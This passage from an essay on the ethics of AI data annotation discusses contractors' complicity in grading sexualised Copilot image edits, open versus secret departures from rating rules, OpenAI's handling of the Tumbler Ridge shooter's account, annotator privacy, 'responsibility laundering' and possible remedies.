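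If 300 contractors do equal amounts of grading, each supplies a third of one per cent of the ratings, and one person quitting would probably change nothing. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that having made no difference does not excuse people who knowingly take part in a joint project. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where almost any single airman could say that the city would have burned without him. Whether the argument applies to Copilot's contractors depends largely on how one describes the project. They intend to help improve an image editor, and presumably few want to help strangers undress women in photographs.

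In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contribute, what they know and how freely they act. By that standard, most Copilot contractors deserve little blame. They contribute little, they don't know what the ratings are for, and some need the money. The suggestive picture of young girls is different, because the possible wrong is very serious and anyone can recognise it.

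This also affects the companies. If a company doesn't tell annotators how it uses their ratings, it can't reasonably blame them for the results.

### Departing from a rule

An annotator who thinks a rule is wrong might want to be stricter or more lenient. One GlobalLogic rater might fail an answer for repeating a user's slur, although the guidelines allow it. Another rater might pass a frank answer about drugs that the guidelines forbid. It's hard to find a principle that lets the first rater follow their conscience but not the second. People who approve of an xAI tutor quietly ignoring the instruction about "woke ideology" might object to a tutor elsewhere quietly marking down every sympathetic answer about feminism.

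It matters more whether the annotator departs from the rule openly. An annotator who declines a task leaves the decision to others and lets them know that there is an objection. But if the annotator records a false label instead, they make a decision they have no authority to make and hide their objection from the people who could change the rule. Similarly, many countries let doctors decline to perform abortions, but few people think this entitles a doctor to mislead the patient.

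Secret departures also tend not to work, because other annotators outvote them and gold labels may expose them.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a contractor has departed from the instructions. The Copilot instructions told contractors to trust their intuition and added, "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters." A contractor who was disgusted by the more explicit edit could pick the tamer one and fairly claim to have followed that instruction, even though the tamer edit did less of what the user had asked. Microsoft presumably wanted intuitions about image quality, but people can't neatly separate those from their moral reactions.

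The usual argument against refusing is that someone less troubled will do the work instead. Bernard Williams illustrated this in 1973 with George, a chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought that judging the choice only by its outcomes ignores George's special responsibility for his own actions. A Copilot contractor may refuse for the same reason, even if the replacement grades more leniently. But George's family needs the income, as many annotators' families do, and it would be harsh to say that every contractor must refuse every sexualised edit. The contractor given the picture of young girls should stop and report it, whatever the task requires.

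### Reporting users and protecting their privacy

Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily have instructions to escalate worrying conversations, while the Copilot contractors apparently had no such instructions. But escalating a case only helps if someone acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

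O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had decided not to report the shooter's account to the police. It hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for reporting. It had since made the criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI learned of the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

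These reviewers were safety staff rather than annotators, and some of them may have judged the danger correctly. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police but Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Other suits blame the company's global affairs team, an allegation OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If either allegation is true, the responsibility lies with whoever overruled the reviewers who raised the alarm.

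On 7 December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argued that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. That is some evidence that the model's safety training worked. But if many of those refusals concerned violence, they were also signs that the user might be dangerous.

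Van Dort explains that companies in the United States may give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but no federal law requires it. They must, however, report child exploitation material once they actually know about it, although they don't have to search for it. This duty falls on the company, so a contractor who sees such material needs a way to tell the company, which a grading form with four questions about image quality doesn't provide. The European Union goes further and requires large platforms to report content that suggests a serious threat to life.

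If every annotator had a duty to call the police, they would report many innocent people. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 violent conversations, of which 10 involve real plans. If they recognise nine of the 10 plans and misjudge only 2 per cent of the rest, they will report nine dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones, many of them probably novelists or angry teenagers. OpenAI has warned of the danger of sending police to people who may have done nothing wrong. Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. That seems better than leaving the decision to an annotator with ten minutes per task or to executives who may worry about publicity.

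Annotators should have a duty to report to the company any apparent child abuse material or apparent plans to hurt someone, and the company should have to give them a quick way to do it. It makes sense for annotators to go to the police themselves only if the danger looks immediate and the company won't act.

Annotators often don't need to know who the user is, but some find out anyway. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, describes contractors who saw the real names, phone numbers and explicit photos of people talking to Meta's chatbots. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but allows access to some personal information for work on personalisation. A company could label each conversation with a code number instead of a name and let only a separate safety team look up the account. An annotator could then report a threat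 without learning the person's name.

That wouldn't protect the people in Copilot's pictures, whose faces were always visible, according to contractors. Microsoft relies on its terms of use in its reply, but a woman whose neighbour uploads her photograph may never have accepted them. The neighbour has already wronged her by asking for the edit, and when a contractor grades it, a stranger sees her picture too. Even the leak that exposed the practice compromised users' privacy, because the documents given to 404 Media included their real prompts and pictures.

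### Dividing the responsibility

When many people contribute to an organisation's decision, it can be hard to find anyone to hold responsible for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Blaming the user doesn't by itself reduce the company's blame, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because someone else robbed the bank.

Microsoft has the most responsibility for Copilot as a system, even if a user who asks it to sexualise a stranger's photo has the most responsibility for that picture. The user is the most obvious wrongdoer, and xAI has made a similar point about people who misused Grok. But Microsoft decides which edits Copilot will make and which requests it sends for grading, and it can see patterns across thousands of requests that no contractor or user can see. It could remove sexualised edits of real people from the grading tasks, or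 stop Copilot from making them.

Contractor firms have less control, but they still have some. Prolific, which recruits for the Copilot work, urged "particular caution" with generative AI in its guidelines because researchers can't fully control what participants see. It therefore knew of the risk and could have insisted that clients include a flag for unsafe content. Firms can also refuse work, as Sama did when it ended its image project for OpenAI. How much a firm can do depends on the arrangement. Michigan Public (2023) reported that subcontractors employed the people who rated Google's search results and advertisements, but that Google assigned their work directly. A firm in that position may have little influence over the ratings, although it still controls pay and support.

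Workers have the least power, but they may still have reason to press for change. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in an unjust system, such as shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops, can share responsibility for improving it without being to blame for it. An annotator could meet that responsibility by joining a union or documenting a bad rule. Young thought people with more power to change things had more responsibility, which again suggests that the companies bear most of it.

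### Statements that shift the blame

Coyne warns that a company can obscure who is responsible by misdescribing what its annotators do. Annotators who really are independent take on part of the responsibility, so a company might advertise their independence while choosing them for agreement, checking them against its own answers and overruling them when it likes. It would then appear to have passed on some of the blame while keeping most of the control. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", a term adapted from work by Rubel, Castro and Pham on "agency laundering".

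The Copilot instructions come close to this. They praise the contractors' intuition, but the criteria leave out the question on which many contractors had the strongest intuitions. However, the instructions were internal, and Coyne's warning is about what companies tell the public. It would be laundering if Microsoft defended a sexualised edit by saying that human reviewers had preferred it, but Microsoft did not claim this in its reply to 404 Media.

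Google's statement that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", which appears in the Guardian article that Casilli reproduces, plays down the raters' influence instead of exaggerating it. Taken at face value, it means that ratings don't change Gemini, so the raters can hardly answer for what Gemini tells users and the responsibility lies with Google.

The statement does fit Coyne's warning in one way. Google called the ratings "external feedback", which suggests independent opinions. But the raters follow detailed guidelines, and some had to meet and settle their disagreements, so they were mostly applying somebody else's judgement.

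With the word "directly", Google's statement is also consistent with ratings influencing which version of Gemini it releases. Android Authority quotes an earlier version of the statement, which adds that raters give feedback on style and format. A company would want this kind of information when choosing between versions of a model.

Google has used other ratings more directly. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* lists uses that Google has disclosed for its search raters' work, including giving its algorithms positive and negative examples. An article posted by the AI Now Institute names Google among the companies that use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither source contradicts the statement about Gemini's raters, because Google could train on some people's judgements and use those of GlobalLogic's raters only for testing. But Rebecca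 Jackson-Artis, the GlobalLogic writer who worried about the chemotherapy answer, said she was entering information into the model as well as rating it, so the statement could be true of the ratings but misleading about the job as a whole.

Surge AI, an Anthropic vendor, had a list of permitted and prohibited websites for workers helping to train Claude, and the list became public in July 2025. According to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, the permitted sources included Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were prohibited. Anthropic replied that the vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that the company had been "unaware of its existence until today".

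If that is true, Anthropic wasn't secretly controlling the rule, so this isn't laundering in Coyne's sense. But it had too little control over a choice that could affect which publications Claude treats as reliable. Ignorance excuses a company only if it took reasonable steps to find out, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether it took steps such as asking Surge for all its working instructions or checking which sources the workers relied on. A developer that trains on annotators' work takes responsibility for it, even if a vendor wrote the rule.

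### Remedies

Companies have tried most of the obvious remedies, at least in part:

| Remedy | Where companies have tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let annotators mark both outputs unacceptable | InstructGPT's annotators could flag harmful content, and GlobalLogic's raters mark violations as well as picking the better answer | The company may ignore the marks |
| Let annotators skip tasks | Scale AI says it allows this, and Google allows it in limited cases | The people who object most drop out of the results |
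| Publish the guidelines | OpenAI and Anthropic publish general principles | Detailed rules have mostly come out through leaks |
| Provide a channel for dissent | OpenAI and Anthropic discussed hard cases with annotators online, and Copilot's contractors had a message board | Nobody has to reply |
| Name an owner for each rule | No known example at these companies | The owner may lack the power to change the rule |

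Marking both outputs unacceptable would have helped the Copilot contractors most, but only if Microsoft used the marks in training. If 70 of 100 contractors prefer edit A to edit B, the reward for A is 0.85 higher. If the company also asks whether Copilot should have declined, and 90 of the 100 would rather it had declined than delivered A, the reward for declining is 2.2 higher than the reward for A. Training would then push the model towards declining. If the company instead throws out pairs that contractors mark as unacceptable, their objection has no effect on training.

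Skipping protects the annotator but can hide the problem from the company. If 40 of 100 contractors skip a sexualised edit and 60 grade it, the company may see only 60 ordinary ratings, so it should record why people skip. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google stopped letting its raters skip tasks for lack of expertise, but they could still skip if a lot of information was missing or if the content was harmful and needed special consent forms. The exception for harmful content is useful, but it depends on someone having classified the content correctly, and the Copilot contractors said they sometimes opened tasks without knowing what was in them.

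Publishing detailed guidelines would let outsiders see what annotators have to approve. It might also help people get around the rules. A company could reasonably hold back some examples about weapons for that reason, but the risk doesn't justify keeping the criteria for a skirt edit secret.

Microsoft's history suggests that an internal channel isn't enough. In 2024 one of its engineers, Shane Jones, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexualised images from Copilot Designer, an earlier image tool. Fortune (2024) reported that he had spent three months trying to get his concerns addressed, and that Microsoft said it had pointed him to its "robust internal reporting channels". Stuff (2024) reported the following week that Microsoft had blocked some prompts, including "pro choice" and "pro life". The publicity may have had more effect than his internal complaints, though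 blocking both phrases was a crude fix that also stops harmless requests. A contractor hired through Prolific has less chance of being heard than a senior engineer like Jones and can lose the work more easily, so a useful channel would need a deadline for replies and protection against dismissal.

If each rule had a named owner, those complaints could go to that person. The company would record who approved the rule, why, and who can overrule that person. At Microsoft, somebody would have had to approve sending sexualised edits of real people to contractors who had no way to object. OpenAI's records of the Tumbler Ridge decision could show whether Altman, the global affairs team or someone else made it. The owner would need the authority to change the rule, or the company would only be choosing in advance whom to blame.
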